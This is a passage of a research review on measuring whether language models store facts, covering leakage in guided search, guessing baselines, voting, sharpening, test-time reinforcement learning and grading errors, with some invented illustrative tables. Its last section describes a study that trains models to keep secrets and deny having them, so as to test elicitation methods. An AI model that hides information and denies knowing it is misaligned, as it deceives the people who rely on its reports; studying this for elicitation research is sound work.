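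Elicitation research often aims to find out whether a model can produce a fact at all. For that purpose, an evaluator who holds the answer key can reasonably use it to estimate what the model could reach with perfect selection. A user with a new question has no key, so the objection by Kamoi and colleagues is decisive against presenting oracle results as the accuracy of a usable system. It does not rule out using them as estimates of coverage, but such an estimate means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts and a comparison with guessing.

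### Answers planted by the search

Steering creates a further problem when a search tries to maximize the likelihood reward, which increases with the probability of the reference answer. One of the highest-scoring traces it can find is "The engineer was" followed by the correct name, which the model then only has to copy. This is answer leakage, meaning that information from the reference answer has passed into the trace.

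Leakage can happen even if nobody shows the model the answer. Suppose a model has stored nothing about who designed the lighthouse. Each of its traces names one of 100 engineers at random, and the model then repeats that name with a probability of 95%. Among 200 traces, there is an 87% chance that at least one names the correct engineer. If one does, a search that keeps the highest-scoring trace will select it and report a 95% probability for the correct answer.

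The information came from the choice of trace. Choosing one of 200 traces can convey up to log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, which is more than the 6.6 or so bits needed to identify one of 100 equally likely engineers. A larger search can convey more information, so its best score is weaker evidence of what the model stored.

### Controls for leakage and luck

As a control, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman and colleagues) removed statements that reveal the answer. A guided search could apply the same filter before it scores a trace. The filter can miss indirect hints, such as the engineer's initials or the title of a biography. It can also discard real recall, since a model that remembers a name will often write it in the trace. An alternative would be to cut each trace just before the answer first appears and measure the answer's probability there. None of the studies above tested this.

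Running the same search toward a plausible wrong answer would show how much the search can achieve by itself. This is also a suggestion, not an established method for reasoning traces, although Sok and colleagues used a similar comparison for first tokens. Each wrong answer should be of the same type as the correct one, be about as probable before the search, and get the same search budget. The table gives invented results for two models.

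| Target of the search | Best probability found, model A | Best probability found, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct engineer | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| First wrong engineer | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Second wrong engineer | 0.22 | 0.90 |

Model B has the higher score for the correct engineer, but the search can make it give almost any name. Model A is much easier to steer toward the correct name than toward the others, which suggests that it stores something about the answer. Two wrong targets are too few for a firm conclusion, because the correct name would rank first by chance a third of the time. With 19 wrong targets, this would happen only 5% of the time.

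A separate control is needed for guessing. For multiple-choice questions, the random baselines above are enough. Open questions have no fixed list of options, but Huang and colleagues point out that even a random number generator may eventually hit the answer to a math problem if it is stopped when its output matches the label. For factual questions, a stronger guesser could submit the most common answers to other questions of the same type, in order of frequency, with as many tries as the search. None of these studies included one. If the answer is one of 50 equally likely years, for example, ten tries with a stop signal would succeed 20% of the time without any knowledge of the event.

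## Choosing a path without a reference answer

A system that answers new questions has no answer key, so it needs another signal to choose among reasoning paths. Most available signals come from the model itself. They measure how often it reaches an answer, how much probability it assigns to that answer, or how consistent its judgments are with each other. These signals help only if the model tends to favor correct answers over wrong ones.

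### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is reliable only when the correct answer has a larger total probability than any other answer. The lighthouse example does not meet this condition. The table adds the probability of answering with the famous engineer, the wrong answer that won the earlier vote.

| Kind of trace (invented) | Probability of the trace | Chance of the correct engineer | Chance of the famous engineer |
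|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the engineer's other lighthouses | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Lists famous engineers of the period | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Confuses the port with another of the same name | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| All traces | 1.00 | 0.255 | 0.400 |

The model recalls the engineer's other lighthouses in only a fifth of its traces, so the answer from traces that list famous engineers wins the vote. If the model recalled the other lighthouses in every trace, a vote over enough samples would nearly always be right. The correct engineer would become the most common answer if these useful traces made up more than about 36% of the total and the other two kinds kept their relative shares.

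*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the most common answer in a small sample may differ from the model's most common answer overall. Taking more samples helps only with the second. If the two engineers' probabilities were swapped, so that the correct engineer was more likely, the wrong engineer would still get more votes about 22% of the time with ten samples, but at most 4% of the time with a hundred.

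*Beyond Reasoning* tested voting on closed-book questions by sampling 32 direct answers per question from each of three models and returning the most frequent one. The gains over a single greedy answer were marginal, and votes over 8, 16 or 64 samples did about as well. This suggests that when these models answer wrongly, the wrong answer is usually their most common one. *Inside-Out* similarly found a gain of less than one percentage point from voting over 1,000 samples.

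Both tests used direct answers. A vote over full reasoning paths might do better, because reasoning can change which answer is most common. But in the closed-book HotpotQA test in *Language Agent Tree Search*, voting beat a single step-by-step answer by only four questions out of 100.

### Confidence and self-evaluation

A system can instead choose the answer that the model gives with the most confidence. CoT-decoding uses the gap between the two most probable tokens. Another measure, which *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines with voting, is token confidence:

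C = −(1/k) · Σ log P(j)

P(j) is the probability of the j-th most probable next token, and the sum covers the top k. C is high when one token has nearly all the probability and the others have very little. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of about 2.31, while 0.50 and 0.40 give about 0.80. The formula does not depend on whether the leading token is correct, so a model that gives the wrong engineer a probability of 0.98 scores higher than one that splits its probability between the right engineer and another.

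The model can also judge each proposed answer itself. In *Inside-Out*, the resulting P(True) score ranked answers better than generation probability did, although it put "BMW" above "Volvo" on the question about the Volvo bus.

Judgments of truth can also track some other feature of the text. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods ranging from simple true-or-false prompts to classifiers on hidden states. They gave Llama-3.1-8B correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When the prompt asked whether real political statements were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better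 than their accuracy.

### Sharpening the probability of a whole path

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use the model's probabilities to choose entire paths. They raise the probability of each path to a power α and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. When α is above 1, this shifts probability from improbable paths to probable ones.

Lowering the temperature also favors probable text, but it does so one token at a time. The difference appears in the weight that each method gives to a possible next token:

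- whole path: Σ p(path)^α
- token by token: (Σ p(path))^α

Sharpening whole paths and lowering the temperature both weight a token by summing over all the paths that continue from it. Sharpening raises each path's probability to a power before adding, so one very probable continuation counts for more than several moderately probable ones with the same total. Lowering the temperature adds the probabilities before applying the power, so only the total matters.

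Suppose a trace can start with token A, which has one continuation, or token B, which has three. The table shows both methods with α = 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

| Path (invented) | Original probability | Whole path sharpened | Lower temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then its only continuation | 0.40 | 57% | 31% |
| B, then any one of three continuations | 0.20 each | 14% each | 23% each |

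Lowering the temperature makes the most probable path less likely to be sampled, because that path doesn't start with B, the more probable first token. Sharpening the distribution over whole paths makes that path more likely to be sampled.

This does not always help recall, because sharpening penalizes an answer that the model can reach in many different ways. If all three continuations of B lead to the same answer, that answer has a total probability of 60% and would usually win a vote. Sharpening reduces its share to 43% with α = 2 and to 16% with α = 4, the value that Karan and Du used.

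There are too many paths to calculate the sharpened distribution directly, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The procedure then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. It repeats this ten times before moving to the next block. The probability of accepting a new version x′ in place of the current version x is

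min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α · q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)}

Here p is the model's probability for the text, and q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. If the procedure is equally likely to propose either version from the other, and the new version is half as probable, it accepts the change with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. On MATH500, the rewriting took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy with a sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster.

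| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 27.8% | 40.0% | 27.3% |
| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 35.3% | 47.8% | 29.3% |
| Whole path sharpened | 74.8% | 38.9% | 50.8% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 39.9% | 40.6% | 35.9% |

Karan and Du emphasize that their method comes close to reinforcement learning without training or reference answers. But on MATH500, lowering the temperature produced about three-quarters of the gain for both models. On harder problems from the 2022 to 2024 AIME competitions, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found no improvement over standard sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base. Across all the AIME problems tested, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7%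 to 13.1%. Repetitive text is often highly probable, so a method that favors probable text can also favor repetition.

Sharpening can also strengthen a confident factual error. In the Volvo example, the model was about 63 times as likely to answer "BMW" as "Volvo". Raising both probabilities to the fourth power would increase that ratio to about 16 million. A reasoning trace might change the ratio before sharpening, but sharpening cannot change which of two paths is more likely.

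### Training on majority answers

The same signals can replace the reference answer in training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer. The model samples 64 responses to each question, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Training then updates the model's weights on 32 of the responses, and the next round repeats the vote with the updated model.

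Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, the changes for six models ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points. A trained model can do better than the original model's majority vote because its labels may improve as it learns.

Zuo and colleagues explain how training can work even when many labels are wrong. When a label is wrong, a different wrong answer still correctly gets zero, which they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's errors were scattered. Its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses. However, the 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was correct about 13% of the time. Giving every response zero would have taught the model nothing, but those rewards would have been right about 87% of the time.

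Lucky hits should be rarer when errors cluster around one answer. In the lighthouse example, the label would be the famous engineer, so the 40% of paths that give this answer would wrongly get a reward of 1, and the 25.5% that name the correct engineer would wrongly get 0. Only the remaining 34.5% would get the right reward, and the update would make the correct answer less probable. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers for errors to spread across, which may partly explain the small changes on GPQA.

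Average accuracy can hide this damage. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual mathematics problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models could solve 44.5% of the problems before training, and training mostly made those answers more consistent. The models learned to solve only 0.7% of the problems, and their accuracy fell on 21.6%. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first but almost none by the last third of training. The model rarely recovered on such problems.

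The damage varied by model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B but on only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them. Lin and colleagues reduced the damage by giving less weight to labels that keep changing, giving small rewards to common minority answers, and skipping some updates when a once-disputed answer becomes dominant. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with the original method to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

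### Training on unfiltered responses

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, removed the reward altogether. Their method, SePT, has a model write one response to each question and trains it to reproduce that response, right or wrong. The updated model writes the next batch of responses. In early rounds, the model samples at a lower temperature than the one used in training, so its most likely tokens appear more often and training reinforces them.

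If training matched each batch perfectly, it would have the same effect as lowering the temperature. But all questions share the same weights, so training on one response can change how the model answers other questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 22.7% to 39.5%. The comparison model used the temperature that gave it the best average over several sample counts.

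On the same average, the gain was clearly above zero for only two of nine models, both from the Qwen2.5 family. Li and colleagues warn that sampling at a low temperature can reinforce confident errors as well as correct choices.

### Searching for consistent labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement across a whole dataset. Their method labels claims as true or false so that the model can predict each label from all the others. It scores a set of labels as

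U = α · P − I

P is the sum of the log probabilities of the labels, each given all the others. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labeled "true". The constant α balances the two terms and is unrelated to the power in path sharpening.

The search starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. It then picks another claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. Occasionally it also keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it escape a poor starting point. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

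On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-70B reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels and 63.0% with an earlier unsupervised method. This is strong evidence that the model could tell many true claims from false ones without being taught which were true, although the researchers could not rule out that Llama had seen the benchmark in its original training.

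The method finds whichever consistent distinction is most prominent to the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues made a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem didn't involve mentioning the sun. The failure that Canavan and colleagues found on political statements is harder to notice, because the labels follow a consistent pattern that is not the truth. They tested a related method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy, not this exact method.

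### Gains from random rewards

A higher score after training does not prove that the reward contained useful information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

Researchers disagree about the cause. The training algorithm limits how far each update can change a token's probability, which may strengthen habits the model already has. The benchmark may also have been in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on newly generated calculations, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Others point to the strength of the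 starting model, because some non-Qwen models have also improved.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats the effect as a way to measure what a model can already do. The researchers trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The instruction apparently brought out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

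Studies of reference-free rewards need a control run with random rewards, more than one family of models, and a low-temperature baseline. Lowering the temperature alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points in Karan and Du's tests. The same controls would help with factual questions, since random rewards might teach a model to answer more briefly or clearly, which could raise its score without improving its recall. *Beyond Reasoning* compared only training methods that used correct answers, so it does not measure this effect.

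### A calibrated judge

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward. The judge was calibrated so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. It never sees the reference answers to the training questions, but the calibration used 1,024 labeled answers from other models. The paper also includes a control with random rewards.

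They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and changed only the reward:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Standard judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge clearly beat random rewards, but its lead over the standard judge was within the margin of error.

The result was weaker on 1,758 problems that the model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The calibrated judge, which here also gave partial credit for correct steps, raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key. That difference was not statistically significant, but the model learned the training problems more slowly with the judge than with the answer key. The judge had become overconfident. Its estimates averaged 28%, but 17% of the answers were correct. Correct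 answers received an average score of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0.

The judge's size also complicates elicitation. It has about 26 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the model it trained. If the judge rewarded the correct name of an engineer, the fact might have come from the judge's weights rather than the trained model's. Using a copy of the trained model as the judge would avoid this, but the copy would share the model's errors.

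### Which signals have been tested on facts

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. The table shows how far the studies above tested each signal on stored facts.

| Signal | Test on stored facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Open closed-book questions | Marginal gains |
| P(True) | Ranking proposed answers | Better than generation probability |
| Whole-path sharpening | None | |
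| Training on majority answers | None | |
| Training on unfiltered responses | None | |
| Consistent labels | Judging claims in TruthfulQA | Close to training on correct labels |
| Calibrated judge as a reward | None | |

GPQA questions require some scientific knowledge, but they also require reasoning and list the correct answer among the options. Judging a claim is also easier than producing a name. In *Inside-Out*, a classifier on hidden states improved the choice among open-ended answers, but it needed labeled examples.

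The weak results for voting suggest that training on majority answers would not help much with recall. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 30% of Natural Questions correctly with greedy decoding, and voting barely improved on that, so roughly two-thirds of the majority labels would be wrong. *Learning on the Job* (2025) notes that the method requires structured answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. For names, a program would first have to group different wordings of the same answer. A direct test would be to train a model on closed-book questions and track each question separately, as Lin and colleagues did for mathematics.

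### Questions that nobody can answer

Reference-free signals would be most valuable where no person knows the answer. Wen and colleagues approximated this case with a task that people do badly, telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, and the model trained on consistent labels about 80%. They could check these figures because the bloggers had stated their gender. Without that information, they would have known only that the labels were consistent.

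Consistency cannot distinguish a truth from an error repeated throughout the training data. Suppose an early guidebook named the wrong engineer for the lighthouse and every later source copied it. The model would name that engineer in most of its traces, rate the answer as true, and give consistent answers to related questions. If 95% of its samples would agree with the guidebook whether it was right or wrong, their agreement is no evidence either way. Samples from one model are not independent evidence, and another model trained on the same sources would probably repeat the error.

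*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect consistency to help on average. It describes several of these methods as searches for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under a pretrained model, and argues that such a model is the best practical guide when labels are scarce. This argument does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

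Canavan and colleagues found that low confidence, which would be a useful warning, often does not appear. They mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, and every unsupervised method they tested was roughly as confident in the opinions as in the math. They warn that such failures can stay hidden, because the people who most need these methods have no labels to check them against.

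Researchers can estimate a method's reliability by testing it on similar, settled questions with the answers withheld. But settled questions usually have more written about them, so the method may do worse on unsettled ones. For the lighthouse, a better check would be evidence that did not come from the model or the guidebook, such as a signed contract in the port's archive.

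## Testing whether an elicited answer shows knowledge

Even when researchers have an answer key, a correct answer at the end of a search does not prove that the model stored the fact. The grader may have made a mistake, or the model may have guessed. Training on similar questions may have taught it the answer, or the method may have suggested it. Grading mistakes can also hide knowledge that the model has.

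### Correct answers in the wrong words

El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, give the example of a question about who owns Villiers, a Paris Métro station. A model might answer "RATP Group" when the reference answer is "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". Exact matching rejects this correct answer. Approximate matching does no better, because the wrong answer "Paris" is closer in spelling to the reference answer than "RATP Group" is. In their earlier work on legal questions, Mistral-7B scored 7.8% with exact matching and 60.1% with hand-written rules that allowed for such variations.

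Their solution, retrieval-constrained decoding, makes the model write names exactly as they appear in the answer key. For each question, a program takes a list of candidates from YAGO, a database of facts. For the Métro question, the candidates are everything the database lists as an owner. The model can then choose only tokens that continue a name on the list. Once it has written "RATP", for example, the rest of the official name may be the only option. The model can give several names, since many questions have more than one correct answer.

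The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's names that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct names that it gives):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The answer key lists four makers of the Delta rockets. A model that names only McDonnell Douglas has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4, so its F1 is 0.4. The table gives average F1 scores, as percentages, on questions drawn from YAGO.

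| Decoding | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| Limited to 3.6 million entity names | 29.1 | 35.8 |
| Limited to candidates for that type of question | 33.0 | 46.0 |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary decoding underestimates what models know, but differences in wording explain only part of the gain from restricting answers to a list. The list of 3.6 million names standardizes the wording but gives the model little information about the answer. It accounts for 8.3 of the 12.2 points gained by the smaller model, but only 3.5 of the 13.7 points gained by the larger one. The rest came from the shorter lists, which also rule out many wrong answers. In one case, the constraint changed a model's answer about the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni* from "Punjabi" to "Hindi", which is correct. Having a judge model grade the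 unconstrained answers would help separate the effect of standardizing the wording from that of ruling out wrong answers.

Checking whether a response contains the reference answer has the opposite problem of accepting too many responses. One unconstrained response about the Delta rockets named McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed Martin and United Launch Alliance. This check would accept it, although Lockheed Martin is not in the answer key.

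Judge models avoid many of these mistakes, but the choice of judge still affects the result. On the 200 answers that people graded for *Beyond Reasoning*, the gain from training was 8 points using the human grades and between 6 and 14 points using grades from six judge models.

### Errors in the answer key

Even a perfect grader gives the wrong result if the reference answer is wrong. El Hamdani and colleagues used YAGO because its consistency rules remove about 28% of the facts in Wikidata, the larger database it draws on. Wikidata lists "independent politician" as a political party, for example, so a model graded against it could lose points for a better answer.

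SimpleQA-Verified, which Gekhman and colleagues used in their tests of reasoning, deals with the same problem in SimpleQA. Its creators filtered the original questions down to 1,000, made corrections, and adapted the grading instructions.

Errors in the answer key do more damage when a method makes many attempts. Suppose a model knows the year of an event, but the key lists the wrong year. If the model answers once, its correct answer is marked wrong, but over 100 samples it may eventually produce the key's wrong year, which pass@100 will count as a success. A search guided by the reference answer would steer the model toward that wrong year.

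### Guessing with many tries

Pass@k rises with k even if the model only guesses at random. Suppose a question has 20 equally plausible answers and the model picks one at random each time. A single guess is correct 5% of the time. Fifty independent guesses all miss with probability 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so at least one is correct about 92% of the time. The table shows how this probability depends on the number of plausible answers.

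| Equally plausible answers | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 50 guesses | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |

Researchers can therefore reduce the effect of guessing by choosing questions with many possible answers. Partly for this reason, Gekhman and colleagues used only four of the 24 question types in EntityQuestions, including a book's author and a person's spouse. They excluded types that were easy to guess, such as a person's profession. There are relatively few professions, and a model can default to common ones.

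A question with many possible answers can still be easy to guess if a few of those answers are very common. There are thousands of record labels, but if ten of them represented 40% of the artists in a test set, a program that guessed those ten for every artist would have a pass@10 of 40% without using any information about the artists. Some questions also contain clues. A model could guess the language of a television series from its title, or an author's nationality from their name.

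A chance baseline measures how well such guessing scores. El Hamdani and colleagues found the most common answer to each type of question in millions of facts outside their test set, then gave that answer every time. This scored 5.1 on the YAGO questions and 3.4 on KAMEL, a set of more specialized questions. Constrained decoding raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on KAMEL from 0.1 to 3.4. This increase is not evidence that the method recovered hidden knowledge, because always giving the most common answer scores just as well.

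That baseline makes only one guess per question, so a fair comparison for pass@k is the guesser described earlier, with k tries. If a model scores 95% and the guesser 92%, one can estimate how much of the difficult remainder the model solved:

(0.95 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) ≈ 0.38

Assuming, for simplicity, that the model either knows an answer or guesses as well as the baseline, it knows about 38% of the answers. Because the baseline is so high, small errors in either score change this estimate a lot, so a smaller k or harder questions would work better.

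### Requiring more than one correct sample

Another way to limit the effect of luck is to require a minimum share of correct samples. Calderon and colleagues required more than half of a model's eight responses to be correct. A model guessing among 20 equally plausible answers would get at least one of eight right about 34% of the time, but it would get at least five right in only about one in 65,000 sets of eight.

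*Beyond Reasoning* used a weaker rule to sort its training questions. If only one or two of 128 samples were correct, the researchers left the question out of their comparison of training subsets, because they could not distinguish so few successes from random noise. The next group started at three correct samples. Whether three is enough depends on the question:

| Equally plausible answers | Chance that a guesser gets at least 3 of 128 right |
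|---|---|
| 20 | 96% |
| 200 | about 3% |
| 2,000 | about 0.004% |

With 20 plausible answers, we would have to require at least 14 correct samples out of 128 to keep a guesser's chance of success below 1%. With 2,000 plausible answers, a guesser would get at least two correct samples only about 0.2% of the time. But in a test of 1,000 such questions, we would still expect a guesser to do this on about two of them, so a few impressive examples from a large test are weak evidence of knowledge.

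A high minimum also excludes facts that the model stores but rarely produces, which are the ones elicitation aims to find. *Beyond Reasoning* describes its count of correct samples as a measure of how easily the model produces a fact, and says that zero correct samples do not prove that the model lacks it. For a study of hidden knowledge, it makes more sense to test whether the model answers correctly more often than chance. Testing whether most samples are correct is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the model.

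Neither rule detects a model that always makes the same guess. If it answers "Hindi" for every Indian television series, all 128 of its samples will be correct whenever the answer is Hindi. The most-common-answer baseline reveals this, because it shows how many questions such a habit would answer correctly.

### Facts that appear in the training questions

When an elicitation method includes training, the model may learn a test answer from the training questions. Removing identical questions is not enough, because the same question can be worded differently. Training on either "Who wrote *Kim*?" or "Which author is responsible for the novel *Kim*?" would teach the model the same answer.

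*Beyond Reasoning* used a two-stage filter to remove such overlaps. A program first converted every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test question, it found up to ten training questions with a similarity score above 0.8. A language model then checked whether any of these asked for exactly the same fact. If one did, the researchers removed the test question.

| Dataset | Test questions before | After | Share removed |
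|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 3,300 | 8.6% |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 10,802 | 4.5% |
| PopQA | 9,011 | 8,689 | 3.6% |
| SimpleQA | 2,198 | 2,192 | 0.3% |

These shares are large enough to affect scores. If a model knew none of the overlapping answers on Natural Questions and then learned them all, its score would rise by 8.6 points without any improvement in recall. But the gains on the filtered questions were about 13 to 16 points, so this kind of overlap cannot explain them unless the filter missed much of it.

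By design, the filter keeps test questions that share only a subject or an answer with a training question. If the answer to a training question is "Rudyard Kipling", a test question about a different Kipling book can stay. This is reasonable because the two facts are different, but training could still make the model more likely to guess Kipling. The researchers also trained on one dataset and tested on another, again removing overlaps. Accuracy rose in all combinations that did not involve SimpleQA, so the gains do not depend entirely on patterns specific to one dataset.

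A test of stored knowledge assumes that the model's original training data contained the fact. But if the data also contained the test question with its answer, the model could repeat the answer without being able to use the fact in any other way. Rewording the question helps to check for this.

### Hints that produce false answers

A method can also push a model into giving answers it would otherwise withhold. This raises the score on questions that have an answer, even if the model is no better at recalling it. A test can detect this problem only if it includes negative items, where the correct response is that there is no answer.

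In *TREAT*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) built such a test for mathematical theorems. They rewrote each theorem's main condition in an equivalent but unfamiliar form. For example, a ≤ b might become "there is a number s ≥ 0 such that b = a + s". Models then had to name the theorem or answer "NONE". The main test had 960 items, six for each of 160 theorems that all the models had reported knowing in standard form. The best model, GPT-5.4 Pro, named the correct theorem for 60.7% of the items.

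They then gave three other models a second attempt at items where the model had answered "NONE" or produced unusable output. Some prompts asked the model to try again, and others added a hint about the theorem's area of mathematics. They also used the same prompts on 960 negative items, which were altered statements that resembled a real theorem but did not match any.

| Model | Second prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False names on negative items |
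|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Try again | 46.98% | 58.33% | 185 of 960 |
| | Hint | 46.98% | 63.12% | 329 of 960 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Try again | 52.81% | 60.83% | 93 of 960 |
| | Hint | 52.81% | 70.10% | 0 of 960 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | Try again | 46.88% | 74.90% | 0 of 960 |
| | Hint | 46.88% | 77.50% | 0 of 960 |

The hint raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy by 16.15 points, or about 155 items, but the model also falsely named a theorem for 34.27% of the negative items. This suggests that the hint partly just made the model more willing to name a theorem, and that the accuracy gain overstates how much hidden knowledge it brought out. The other two models made large gains with the hint and named no theorems falsely, which is much better evidence that they recognized the theorems.

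The gains have other explanations too. The researchers kept every answer that was already correct, so a second prompt could raise accuracy but not lower it. A quarter of Qwen3 Coder's original responses were in an invalid format, and asking it to try again produced nearly all of its gain, so better formatting may explain much of that gain. The hint added only 2.6 points beyond trying again for Qwen3 Coder, compared with 4.8 for Gemma 3 27B and 9.3 for Gemma 3 12B. The paper also does not report how often the models named a theorem for the negative items without a second prompt, so it is unclear how many of the false names the prompts caused.

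The same test would work for factual recall. Researchers could ask who designed the lighthouse at ports that have never had one, using the same search as for real lighthouses. If the search produced an engineer's name for a third of the invented lighthouses, its answers about real ones would deserve less trust. Retrieval-constrained decoding would do badly unless its list of allowed answers included an option such as "none", because the model would otherwise have to choose a name.

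A guided search can put an answer into the trace, and negative items do not detect this. Running the same search toward plausible wrong answers, as described earlier, is a better check.

### Repeating the question and the search

A model that knows a fact should usually be able to state it more than once and in response to different wordings. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of consistency on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related tasks.

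The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and with several tries they solved every family of prompt variants at least once. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be correct consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

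Part of such a drop is arithmetic, because a model that is correct 97% of the time on each independent try will be correct four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The results also provide little direct evidence about factual recall, because 73% of the wrong answers were on visual tasks and the researchers chose prompts that at least one of five models had already failed. But the same method could distinguish a fact that a model can state reliably from one that it produced once in 100 samples.

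To test an answer found by search, an evaluator should repeat the whole search with a reworded question. Rerunning only the last step from the successful trace would show that this trace leads to the answer, which is already known from the search, but not whether the model could find such a trace again.

Repetition is also a poor test if the search uses the reference answer to decide when to stop. With 20 equally plausible answers and up to 50 guesses per search, a model guessing at random would succeed in 92% of searches, and would succeed four times in a row about 73% of the time. If the search had to choose its answer without the reference, repeated success would be much stronger evidence of knowledge, because a guesser would be correct four times in a row only once in 160,000 attempts.

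Inconsistent answers are harder to interpret. Calderon and colleagues found that a model may fail on a reversed question because it can recall the fact in only one direction, so the rewordings should all ask for the same answer. Even then, a model that names the correct engineer in three of four wordings has probably stored something about the lighthouse.

### Models with a known secret

Researchers can never be certain which ordinary facts a model has stored. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training models to hold a particular piece of information and deny having it. Researchers can then test whether an elicitation method recovers information they know the model has.

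They built three kinds of model. The first has a secret word, such as "gold", and gives hints about it without saying it. The word does not appear in the prompt or the training data, so the model has to infer it from hints during training. The second gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction says. This secret is not parametric knowledge, because the prompt supplies it.

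The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required the information. For example, they asked the secret-word model to pick a word and give hints about it, then checked whether it had picked the secret word. The original models, without this training, scored at or near chance. The trained models did about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret.

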